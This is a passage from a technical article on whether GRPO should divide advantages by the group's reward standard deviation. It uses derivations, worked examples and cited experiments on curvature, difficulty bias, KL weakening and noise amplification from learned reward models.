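$$A_1^{\mathrm{group}}=\frac{(r_1-r_2)/2}{|r_1-r_2|/\sqrt2}=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(r_1-r_2)}{\sqrt2},\qquad A_2^{\mathrm{group}}=-A_1^{\mathrm{group}}.$$

When a group has two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Over many pairs, an answer's average advantage therefore depends on how often it scores higher than another of the policy's answers, regardless of the margin.

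Dividing by the group's standard deviation can reverse the direction of the expected update. Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, with an average score of 2.3.

| Score | Probability | Average centred advantage | Average group-normalized advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1.15 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.65 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 3.85 | 0.57 |

In any single pair, both methods reinforce the same answer. On average, though, centring penalizes the middle answer and GRPO reinforces it. The middle answer scores below the policy's average but wins more often than it loses. Centring weights each nine-point loss nine times as heavily as a one-point win, while GRPO weights them equally.

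### The random divisor in larger groups

The same bias exists in larger groups. The divisor $s$ depends on which answers the policy produced, so the average of $\hat g_{\mathrm{centred}}/s$ is generally not the average of $\hat g_{\mathrm{centred}}$ divided by a constant. *SocialRL* (2026), a paper on training models for multi-turn social interaction, proves that this bias shrinks in proportion to $1/G$, so for a large group, GRPO's expected update on one prompt is close to the ordinary policy gradient divided by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the scores over all the policy's possible answers. The theorem requires $\sigma > 0$.

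Scores of 0 and 1 are an exception. Bay and Yearick show that if $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, the update is exactly

$$\hat g_{\mathrm{group}}=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar u_+-\bar u_-\big),$$

where $\bar u_+$ and $\bar u_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for correct and incorrect answers. The expected value of $\bar u_+-\bar u_-$ is the same for every mixed group, so the random divisor changes only the size of the expected update. With eight answers, a problem that the policy solves half the time gets 93% of the update it would get from a very large group, and one that it solves 5% of the time gets 54%. Learned reward models give graded scores, so this protection against a change of direction does not extend to them.

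*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* measured how much the division can change where training ends. Its rewards included a bonus for answers that differed from the others in the group. With four answers per prompt, theory predicted that the policy would put 87.5% of its probability on the best answer without the division and 68.6% with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division ended at 69.5%. With six answers, the two predictions were almost identical, but the effect doesn't simply fade as groups grow. These figures don't carry over directly to an ordinary reward model, which scores each answer independently.

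### Groups with equal scores

The division cannot help a group whose scores are all equal. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math would be all correct or all incorrect.

Learned reward models rarely produce exact ties, but they can produce near-ties for two reasons. The first is that the reward model ranks the answers correctly but leaves only small gaps between their scores. Dividing by $s$ removes this problem completely, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. The second is that almost all of the policy's answers deserve the same score. In the earlier example of a reward model that gives 1 to one good answer and −1 to everything else, a policy that writes the good answer once in a thousand attempts gets no signal from more than 99% of groups of eight. When a group does contain one good answer, dividing by $s$ raises that answer's advantage only from 1.75 to 2.47.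 More samples or a better starting policy would help much more.

### A weaker KL penalty

GRPO keeps the KL penalty outside the scores that it normalizes. If the divisor for a prompt were fixed at $\sigma$, the objective for that prompt would be

$$\frac{V(x)}{\sigma}-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac1\sigma\Big(V(x)-\beta\sigma D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big),$$

where $V(x)$ is again the average score. The factor $1/\sigma$ in front doesn't change which policy is best for the prompt, so the effective KL coefficient is $\beta\sigma$. With the $\beta$ of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, it would be about 0.033 for prompt B but only 0.00033 for prompt A. The penalty therefore holds the policy less tightly on low-variance prompts.

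The policy that maximizes this objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/(\beta\sigma)}$. For prompt A, centring alone would let training multiply the odds of the best answer against the worst by at most $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this factor to about $e^{61}$, so the worst answer's probability falls nearly to zero. For prompt B, the factor is already $e^{50}$ without the division. In practice, GRPO recomputes $s$ at every step. As the policy concentrates on a few answers, their scores usually become more similar, which weakens the effective penalty further.

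The result is different if the penalty is part of the reward. Each answer's score is then $r_i-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$, and the division applies to both terms. With a fixed divisor, the effective coefficient stays at $\beta$, so training may speed up but still moves toward the same policy as it would without the division. The original implementation of REINFORCE++ by Hu and colleagues puts the penalty in the reward. Hugging Face's trainer keeps it in the loss but sets $\beta$ to zero by default, which leaves no penalty for the division to weaken.

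### What Adam cancels

Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. It then changes the parameter by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\delta},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is a small constant, by default $10^{-8}$ in Hugging Face's trainer. Multiplying the gradients of all prompts by $c$ multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ by $c$, so the step hardly changes. Shrinking every score by a factor of 1,000, which slows gradient flow a thousandfold, may therefore have little effect under Adam. There are limits to this. The average $v$ covers roughly the last thousand steps, so Adam adapts slowly to a sudden change of scale. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, shrinking the scores also makes the penalty relatively stronger, which Adam does not correct.

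Adam cannot cancel a different factor for each prompt because it rescales only the summed gradient. Capping the gradient's length has the same limitation. Group normalization acts before the sum, so it can change how much each prompt contributes.

Razin and colleagues used Adam for their RLOO and GRPO runs, so a difference in the overall size of the advantages probably explains little of the gap between the two methods. The change in the prompts' relative weights is a more plausible cause.

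### The constructed reward model under each method

A two-prompt example shows how each method treats the constructed reward model's scores. The ordinary prompt has scores of −1, 0, 0 and 1, and the shrunk prompt has the same scores multiplied by 0.001. Their sample standard deviations are 0.816 and 0.000816. As before, the two prompts make up the batch and the global divisor is 2.

| Method | Top advantage, ordinary prompt | Top advantage, shrunk prompt | Ratio |
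|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Globally scaled, then centred | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1,000 |
| Batch-normalized | 1.87 | 0.00187 | 1,000 |
| Group-normalized, $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ | 1.22 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Group-normalized, $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.001 |

Only group normalization restores the shrunk prompt's weight, and $\varepsilon$ determines how fully. A group with standard deviation $s$ keeps a fraction $s/(s+\varepsilon)$ of the full advantage, so it gets half weight when $s = \varepsilon$. If the shrinking factor were $10^{-5}$, the group would keep 7.5% of the full advantage with $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and 89% with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$.

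Current libraries use both values. The default is $10^{-6}$ in ByteDance's open-source training library verl, NVIDIA's `nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo` and ModelScope's `trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage`. Li, Jiang and colleagues, who trained with Hugging Face's library, added $10^{-4}$. (The setting named "epsilon" in that library is the clipping range, 0.2.) If the two halves of the published construction were otherwise alike, its average reward variance of 0.111 implies a standard deviation of about 0.00047 on the shrunk prompts. Even an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-4}$ would then preserve about 82% of the full advantage.

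Whether the policy would keep learning from the shrunk prompts depends on where the KL penalty is applied. If the penalty is part of the reward, with Razin and colleagues' coefficient of 0.05, the best policy for the shrunk prompt multiplies the odds of the best answer over the worst by only $e^{0.002/0.05}$, an increase of about 4%. The first updates would have full strength, but once the odds had shifted by a few percent, the penalty would balance the reward, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify both equally. If the penalty is in the loss instead, the division would magnify only the reward, which would reduce the effective coefficient to about 0.00004 and let the policy move much further.

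Razin and colleagues built their GRPO code on an RLOO trainer, and RLOO as Ahmadian and colleagues describe it includes the penalty in the reward. If the GRPO code does the same, GRPO could fail in the missing experiment on the constructed model even though the division works as intended. Setting $\beta$ to zero would remove this ambiguity.

### A limit on the gain in reward

Even if normalization makes the policy move, the score may rise very little. Let $\pi$ be the policy before training and $\pi'$ the policy afterwards. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, subtracting the constant $V$, the average score under $\pi$, changes nothing:

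$$V'-V=\sum_y(\pi'(y)-\pi(y))\,r(y)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)}-1\right)(r(y)-V)\right].$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

$$V'-V\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi'\|\pi)},\qquad \chi^2(\pi'\|\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved and does not depend on the scores. If the policy starts with equal chances of a good and a bad answer and ends at 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.64 and the score can rise by at most $0.8\sigma$. With scores of 1 and −1, $\sigma$ is 1 and the gain is 0.8. With scores of 0.001 and −0.001, the gain from the same change in behaviour is 0.0008.

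Suppose a small step changes each answer's probability by a fraction proportional to its advantage. With centred advantages, the step increases expected reward by an amount proportional to $\sigma^2$, because smaller reward gaps both shrink the probability changes and reduce how much reward those changes gain. Dividing by $\sigma$ removes the first effect, so the typical size of the fractional changes no longer depends on $\sigma$, but the increase in expected reward is still proportional to $\sigma$.

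The same inequality holds for true quality, with its own standard deviation. On the prompts with shrunk scores, a gain of 0.001 in the training score corresponds to a gain of 1 on ArmoRM's original scale. GRPO could therefore improve the answers on those prompts as much as on the others while the training score barely rose, so a small rise in that score would be a poor sign of failure.

The limit allows large gains when good answers are rare. If an answer has a starting probability of 0.001 and the policy learns to give it every time, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 32, so the score can rise by many times the initial $\sigma$.

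The bound suggests that reward variance should still track proxy gain under GRPO, even if dividing by the group's standard deviation lets the policy move equally far with every reward model. Razin and colleagues' published GRPO runs partly fit this. Across the four public reward models, the correlation between reward variance and proxy gain is 0.91 for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and 0.48 for Pythia-1B, though four points are too few for either correlation to be strong evidence.

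The factor of $\sigma$ also accounts for only a small part of the differences in proxy gain. For the Llama policy, the standard deviation of the highest-variance reward model is only about 13% larger than that of the lowest-variance one, but its proxy gain is twice as large (1.028 against 0.514). Most of that gap must come from how far the policy moved or how closely its movement followed the scores.

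## The case that normalization restores learning

Dividing by the group's standard deviation lets the policy move about as far on a low-variance prompt as on any other. Supporters argue that this is appropriate because a large step is safe when reward variance is low.

### Reward variance and curvature

The argument comes from *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, by Cheng Ge, Heqi Yin and colleagues. Gradient-based optimization relies on the gradient staying roughly the same during each step. Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes. A long step can overshoot and lower the score where curvature is high, while a short step wastes time where it is low. The textbook rule is a step size of $1/L$, where $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature. A single step size for all prompts has to be small enough for the prompt with the highest curvature, so it is smaller than necessary for the rest.

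Ge and colleagues study rewards of 0 and 1 and assume that each question has exactly one correct answer. If the policy gives that answer with probability $p$, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$. They also assume a log-linear policy, in which every answer has a fixed list of numerical features and its probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of them. (A neural network learns its features instead.) For such a policy they prove

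$$\|\nabla_\theta^2\,p\|\;\le\;4M^2\,p(1-p),$$

where $\nabla_\theta^2\,p$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $M$ bounds the size of the features. The curvature therefore vanishes as the policy becomes almost always right or almost always wrong. GRPO divides the question's gradient by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which lengthens the step where the objective is flat.

The convergence theorem also assumes that training uses one random question per step, exact gradients and no KL penalty, and that different questions have orthogonal features, so an update on one question leaves the others unchanged. Without the division, the smallest expected squared gradient on a question over $T$ steps is at most $2n(1-p_0)M^2/T$, where $n$ is the number of questions and $p_0$ is the starting success rate. With the division, this bound is multiplied by about $2.5$ times the average reward standard deviation during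 training. That factor is below 1 if the average standard deviation is below 0.4, which is the standard deviation at a success rate of 20% or 80%. In runs on GSM8K, the factor ended at 0.28 for easy problems and 0.45 for hard ones.

A smaller upper bound does not prove that every run is faster. The theorem also guarantees only a small gradient, and the gradient is already small for a question that the policy almost never solves. If all questions had the same standard deviation, dividing by it would only raise the learning rate. As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, a visible gain also requires the standard deviations to differ among the questions that still provide a signal.

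Their measurements support the assumptions best early in training. They compared the gradients of 4,950 pairs of GSM8K questions. Before training, 97.7% of the pairs were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity between −0.1 and 0.1. By step 500, only 52.4% were. A February 2026 version of the paper replaces orthogonality with a weaker condition that still rules out opposing gradients. About a third of the pairs had opposing gradients by step 500. Reward variance had a correlation of 0.34 with a curvature proxy measured at the same step, and essentially none with the proxy at other steps.

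### Results on mathematics problems

To test the division, Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open math model, for 500 steps with eight answers per question. The table gives final accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across three random seeds.

| Advantage | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-normalized | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
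| Batch-normalized | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| No division | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

The order is the same in every column. The team tried five learning rates for training without the division and used the best one, so the comparison does not favour GRPO. The methods' results overlapped for the first 100 steps. By step 300, accuracy on the hard problems was about 85% with group normalization, 80% with batch normalization and 78% without division. With three seeds, group normalization's final 1.8-point lead over batch normalization on those problems is less than twice its standard error, so chance could explain it. Its leads on the other two sets are clearer.

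In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter version, group normalization scored about 2 points higher than batch normalization and 6 points higher than no division on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics contest. The 2025 NeurIPS abstract of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* also reports a benefit on synthetic tasks.

### From binary rewards to a reward model's scores

The theorem covers only rewards of 0 and 1, but if gradients are exact, its main idea extends to the continuous scores of a learned reward model. Let $\phi_y$ be the features of answer $y$, $\bar\phi$ their average under the policy, $V$ the average score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores. For a log-linear policy and any scores,

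$$\nabla_\theta^2V=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[(r(x,y)-V)\,(\phi_y-\bar\phi)(\phi_y-\bar\phi)^{\top}\Big],\qquad \|\nabla_\theta^2V\|\le 2M^2\sigma.$$

The inequality follows from Cauchy-Schwarz, like the earlier gradient bound. Because $\sigma$ changes as the policy moves, the curvature could grow during a step. But $\log\sigma$ changes by at most $M$ per unit of movement in the parameters, and the normalized gradient $\nabla_\theta V/\sigma$ has length at most $M$. With a learning rate of $1/(4M^2)$, one step can therefore raise $\sigma$ by at most 28%, which is small enough to guarantee that the step increases the average score whenever the gradient is not zero, however small $\sigma$ is.

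The argument works better for continuous scores than for binary rewards. On the prompts where the constructed reward model shrinks the scores by a factor of 1,000, the curvature falls by the same factor. The safe step size is then 1,000 times larger, and dividing by $\sigma$ enlarges the step by exactly that factor. With binary rewards, the curvature bound falls with the variance, $p(1-p)$, so the same reasoning would also permit dividing by the variance and gives no special reason to choose the standard deviation.

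Language models are not log-linear, but Razin and colleagues proved that higher derivatives vanish along with reward variance. This suggests that for neural networks, too, a large step across a plateau is safe if its direction is right.

In practice, the gradient direction is estimated from a few sampled answers. Dividing by the rewards' standard deviation amplifies the sampling noise along with the true gradient, and when gradients from different prompts overlap, the noise from a low-variance prompt also affects the others.

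Errors in the scores are a bigger problem, because they may not shrink when the true differences do. The guarantee above applies to the reward model's score, including its errors. If an accurate checker marks seven answers correct and one incorrect, the incorrect answer really is worse. But when a reward model gives answers nearly equal scores, the one with the lowest score may not be worse than the others.

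Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, on GSM8K with a checker that gave the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. The two runs kept 91% and 106% of the accuracy gain from an accurate checker. With 30% wrong verdicts, the figures were 61% and 83% on a different set of questions. Hou's explanation is that if a fraction $\epsilon$ of verdicts are wrong, the expected gap between correct and incorrect answers shrinks by a factor of $1-2\epsilon$, and the division in normalization cancels this factor.

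The cancellation is not exact, because random verdicts also add variance, which enlarges the divisor. For a question with a 20% success rate and 10% wrong verdicts, the gap in average advantage between correct and incorrect answers falls to 80% of its error-free value with centring alone, but to 73% with GRPO in large groups. At a 5% success rate, it falls to 50% with GRPO. Hou did not test the noisy checker without the division, so the robustness may come from averaging over many samples and from Adam's rescaling.

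### A small reward added to a large one

Training without the division failed most dramatically on a task with two rewards. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call external software tools. One reward was 1 if the answer followed the required format and 0 otherwise. The other ranged from −3 to 3 and measured how well the tool calls matched the reference. GRPO added the two rewards and normalized the sum over four answers per prompt. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark, and averaged the results over five training runs.

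| Training | Correct format | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.74% | 17.88% |
| GRPO without the division | 0% | 29.26% |
| GRPO | 76.33% | 30.18% |
| GDPO | 80.66% | 32.81% |

Without the division, the policy called tools almost as accurately but never used the required format, in any of the five runs.

The difference in scale suggests why. Suppose one of four answers is better than the other three, which are tied. Its centred advantage is 0.75 if it is better only in format, by 1 point, and 4.5 if it is better only in correctness, by the full 6 points. GRPO divides these by the groups' standard deviations, 0.5 and 3, so the better answer gets an advantage of 1.5 in both cases. A group that differs only in format therefore counts as much as one that differs only in correctness.

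Dividing the sum does not help when both rewards vary within a group, because it shrinks both by the same factor. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) therefore normalizes each reward separately within the group and adds the results. It then normalizes the totals over the batch, which keeps their overall size steady. The next table shows the calculation for one group of four answers and omits the normalization over the batch.

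| Correctness | Format | Centred sum | GRPO | Separately normalized, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | −2.5 | −0.71 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | −3.5 | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.00 | 1.73 |

Under GRPO, correct format adds 0.28 to an answer's advantage and correct tool calls add 1.71. Under GDPO, each adds 1.73, because dividing each reward by its own standard deviation removes the difference in scale. GDPO also distinguishes an answer that is better on both rewards from one that is better on only one. With two answers and two binary rewards, GRPO gives the better answer an advantage of 0.71 in either case, while GDPO gives it 0.71 if it is better on one reward and 1.41 if it is better on both.

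This experiment is good evidence that a small reward can lose its effect when added to a large one, and that the division can restore it. The case was favourable because a program computed the format reward, and even small differences in it were real. The experiment does not show that each prompt needs its own divisor, because dividing the correctness reward by 6 before adding would also have matched the scales, and the ablation did not test this. However, Liu, Dong and colleagues found fixed weights unreliable on mathematics problems with a reward for short answers, where cutting that reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran too long.

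Too little weight on format probably isn't the whole explanation either, because the untrained model used the correct format 4.74% of the time and training without the division lowered that rate. The authors suspect instability. They also took their training settings from a GRPO recipe, and those settings may not suit the larger advantages that come from removing the division.

### The difficulty bias

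The main objection to the curvature argument is that GRPO no longer maximizes average accuracy. With binary rewards, the standard deviation is lowest for questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves, so dividing by it gives those questions extra weight. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias, and their Dr. GRPO omits the division to avoid it. Liu, Dong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, from the company that introduced GRPO, also omits the division.

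The extra weight has a simple formula. With centred advantages, the expected update for a question is proportional to $\nabla_\theta p$, so training climbs the average success rate. With the division and a large group, it is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This is the gradient of some function $F(p)$ if $F'(p)=1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The function $F(p)=2\arcsin\sqrt p$ satisfies this, since

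$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt p=\frac{2}{\sqrt{1-p}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt p}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

GRPO with large groups therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the questions, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. A question's weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. An improvement from 5% to 10% counts 1.9 times as much as one from 50% to 55%. By symmetry, raising a question's success rate from 95% to 100% counts as much as raising it from 0 to 5%, which is harder to defend if the aim is to teach new skills.

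"Overweighted" here means relative to average accuracy. Extreme questions still affect the policy less than medium ones. In the simplest case, where each question has one adjustable number that sets the log-odds of success, $\nabla_\theta p$ equals $p(1-p)$. A question with a 5% success rate then has 19% of the effect of a 50% question under centring and 44% under large-group GRPO. With groups of eight, which often contain no correct answer to the hard question, the GRPO figure is about 25%.

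Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 such questions with groups of eight, drawing the starting success rates from Big-Math. Questions with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total update under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the initially hardest quarter of questions was 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Part of that gap may exist because GRPO takes larger steps on every question. The standard deviation of binary rewards never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it makes each GRPO update at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's at the same learning rate. The simulated questions also share no parameters, so a larger update on one cannot harm another.

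Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every question. They differ in which questions the policy improves on first, and in which it leaves unsolved if it cannot solve them all. The extra weight is a bias if the goal is the highest average accuracy, but it may be useful if the goal is progress on questions that the policy rarely solves.

The arcsine objective does not apply to a learned reward model with continuous scores. With binary rewards, the average score determines the standard deviation, which is why the normalized update is the gradient of a single function. With continuous scores, two prompts can have the same average and very different standard deviations, so in general GRPO's update is not the gradient of any fixed objective. A low standard deviation also no longer means that a prompt is easy or hopeless, because the reward model may use a narrow range of scores on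 that kind of prompt. Supporters want division by the standard deviation to correct for this.

### Ablations with little difference

Several experiments with binary rewards found that dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. The original comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO does not isolate the effect of this division, because Liu and colleagues also removed the division by answer length. They mainly found that Dr. GRPO produced much shorter incorrect answers, as they expected from the change in length normalization.

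Hou compared several variants on GSM8K over 80 steps, this time with an accurate checker. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy with two seeds, against 52.6% for a standard GRPO run. These gaps of 0.3 and 1.8 points are about as large as the differences between seeds, and the comparison also tests both changes together.

Even Ge and colleagues found no advantage from group normalization in one of their larger experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 256 MATH problems with three seeds and measured accuracy on the same problems late in training. Group normalization reached 85.9%, batch normalization 85.4% and no division 86.1%, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across seeds. A variant that kept the division but sampled each question with probability proportional to its standard deviation reached 87.1%. On average, this sampling cancels the extra weight that division gives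 to very easy and very hard questions, so the update again points towards higher average accuracy.

At least one ablation favours removing the division. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to express how uncertain it is. Removing the division raised its scores by 0.06 on average across tasks, and they left it out of all later experiments.

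Ge and colleagues attribute their null result partly to the model's high starting accuracy of 68%, which left few questions with mixed groups, and partly to the narrow range of multipliers possible with groups of eight binary rewards. A learned reward model gives continuous scores, which don't limit the multipliers this way, so these small effects are weak evidence of how much the division could help or harm with such a model.

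## The case that normalization amplifies noise

When all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, most of the spread in a learned reward model's scores may be error. GRPO enlarges that spread until it counts as much as real differences in quality on other prompts.

### Signal, error and reliability

Write the score of answer $i$ as

$$r_i=f_i+e_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the answer's true quality on the reward model's scale and $e_i$ is an error with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Suppose the errors are independent of one another and of true quality. The variance of a prompt's scores is then $\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2$, and the share that reflects true quality is the reliability,

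$$R=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}.$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much a prompt counts but not its reliability, because it scales $f_i-\bar f$ and $e_i-\bar e$ by the same factor. With centred advantages, a prompt's total squared advantage is proportional to $\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2$, so a prompt with little spread in both $f$ and $e$ has little influence. With group normalization, every prompt has the same total, and roughly $1-R$ of that total is error.

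For example, two prompts could have the same error, $\tau=0.1$, while the standard deviation of true quality is 0.05 on the narrow prompt and 1.0 on the wide one. The table splits an answer's average squared advantage into signal and error, assuming large groups.

| | Narrow prompt | Wide prompt | Error as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.20 | 0.99 | |
| Centred: signal + error | 0.0025 + 0.01 | 1 + 0.01 | 2% |
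| Group-normalized: signal + error | 0.20 + 0.80 | 0.99 + 0.01 | 40% |

When rewards are only centred, the wide prompt dominates the batch, and error makes up about 2% of the total squared advantage. GRPO gives both prompts the same total squared advantage, which raises the error's share to about 40%, nearly all of it from the narrow prompt.

Errors matter most when they turn a good answer's advantage negative. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often this happens if the errors follow a normal distribution. An answer whose true quality is one standard deviation above the group's mean gets a positive advantage with probability

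$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f)/\tau^2}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In groups of eight, the probability is 70% on the narrow prompt and almost 100% on the wide one. Centring and GRPO make these sign errors equally often, but compared with the wide prompt, GRPO gives the narrow prompt's errors about nine times as much weight as centring does.

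The example assumes that $\tau$ is the same on both prompts. If a reward model compresses all its scores on some prompts, as the constructed reward model did, the errors shrink along with the true differences, so reliability is unaffected and the division only undoes the compression. The group's standard deviation is small in both cases, so GRPO treats them the same way. Much of the disagreement about the division therefore depends on whether a reward model's errors shrink when its scores are close together.

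Zheng and colleagues measured the errors of language models prompted to act as judges. They took 60 travel plans written for two to eight people with conflicting wishes, and made 55 variants of each that changed the order, formatting or wording but not the plan. A perfect judge would give all 55 the same score. For plans of medium and high quality, scored from 1 to 10, the variance across variants averaged 0.59 to 1.28 depending on the number of people, which is a standard deviation of about 0.8 to 1.1 points. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave the same score to the same text, yet its variance across variants reached 1.72, so a perfectly repeatable score can still contain a large error.

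With three or more people, the error variance was smaller for low-quality plans, averaging 0.25 to 0.33. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to scores bunching near the bottom of the scale. These measurements estimate $\tau^2$ for judges, but reliability also depends on how much true quality varies among one policy's answers. If true quality had a standard deviation of half a point, an error variance of 1.10, the average for eight people, would give a reliability of only 0.19.

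### Training with a learned reward model

Li, Zhang and colleagues used the same signal-plus-error model to argue that the division helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. They tested the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They sampled eight answers per prompt and scored them with Athene-RM-8B, a public learned reward model.

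The DARLING paper tests three rewards. The first is the quality score alone. The second multiplies that score by the share of an answer's four-word sequences that no other answer in the group contains. The third, called DARLING, multiplies it by the share of other answers in the group that a trained classifier judges to differ in meaning from the answer being scored. For each reward, the paper compares a model trained with division by the group's standard deviation to one trained without it.

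GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions, and on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0. The AlpacaEval win rates below correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. The last two columns give the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of diversity.

| Reward | AlpacaEval, with division | Without | Arena-Hard, with division | Without | Distinct answers, with division | Without |
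|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.74% | 52.57% | 61.1% | 68.1% | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Quality × new phrasing | 48.48% | 53.82% | 65.3% | 71.9% | 2.79 | 3.59 |
| Quality × new meaning | 51.64% | 55.15% | 69.7% | 68.8% | 3.35 | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results. The exception is the Arena-Hard rate for the reward based on meaning, which fell by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error of roughly three to four points for each Arena-Hard rate. Even the seven-point gain for the quality reward is somewhat uncertain, because the two intervals (57.6% to 65.6% and 64.6% to 70.8%) overlap slightly. The intervals also exclude variation between training runs. The best evidence is the consistency of the AlpacaEval gains, which range from 3.5 to 5.3 points.

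The experiment does not measure Athene-RM-8B's errors, so it cannot show that noise caused the harm. Removing the division also changes the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward, because the penalty was a separate loss term with a fixed coefficient of 0.001. Even with perfect scores, centring alone would give more weight to prompts whose answers differ most in quality, and win rates may be easiest to improve on those prompts. To separate these explanations, one could score the same answers with a second, independent reward model. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the covariance of their scores within a prompt estimates $\mathrm{Var}(f)$, and one could then check whether the harm comes from prompts with low reliability.

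Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested the division on competition mathematics, where a program marked answers right or wrong. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 23.40% with the division and 23.50% without it. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts was 53.42% with the division and 53.37% without it. They attribute the lack of difference to the absence of noise in the rewards. But rewards of 0 and 1 also keep the division's multipliers within a narrow range, as noted earlier, so the division might have made little difference even with a noisy checker. The contrast between the two experiments therefore only weakly supports the noise explanation.

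Experiments in other fields have had mixed results. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, calls the same problem "illusory advantage". Reward models that score one image at a time often give nearly identical scores to a whole group, and the policy then over-optimizes the small gaps that normalization enlarges. Independent errors alone would not cause this, because it requires mistakes that the policy can learn to exploit.

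Li, Jiang and colleagues found in their work on recommendations that the harm depends on the rest of the training setup. With their reward, which is based on the share of people who suggested a title, dividing by the standard deviation can make one vote count as much as 40, even though that vote may be due to chance. If 2.5% of the public would suggest a film, a sample of 40 people gives it one vote on average, and the standard error of the estimated share is about as large as the share itself.

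Training Llama-3.2-3B with this reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation failed after about 850 steps, when the KL divergence from the starting policy rose from 0.6 to 47. That run did not control output length. With length control, training was stable on a different model, Qwen3.5-2B, and the division improved the results. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore consider the amplified vote a worst case.

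### Random outcomes and overconfidence

The division can also cause harm that averaging cannot remove. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of an event, such as the result of a biological experiment. A forecast of $\hat p$ gets a reward of $\ln\hat p$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-\hat p)$ if it does not. This reward is a proper scoring rule, so stating the true probability gives the highest average reward.

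The same outcome determines the reward for every forecast in a group. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the policy forecasts 70% half the time and 80% the other half.

| | Chance | Reward for 70% | Reward for 80% | Lead of the 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.357 | −0.223 | 0.134 |
| Event does not happen | 0.3 | −1.204 | −1.609 | −0.405 |

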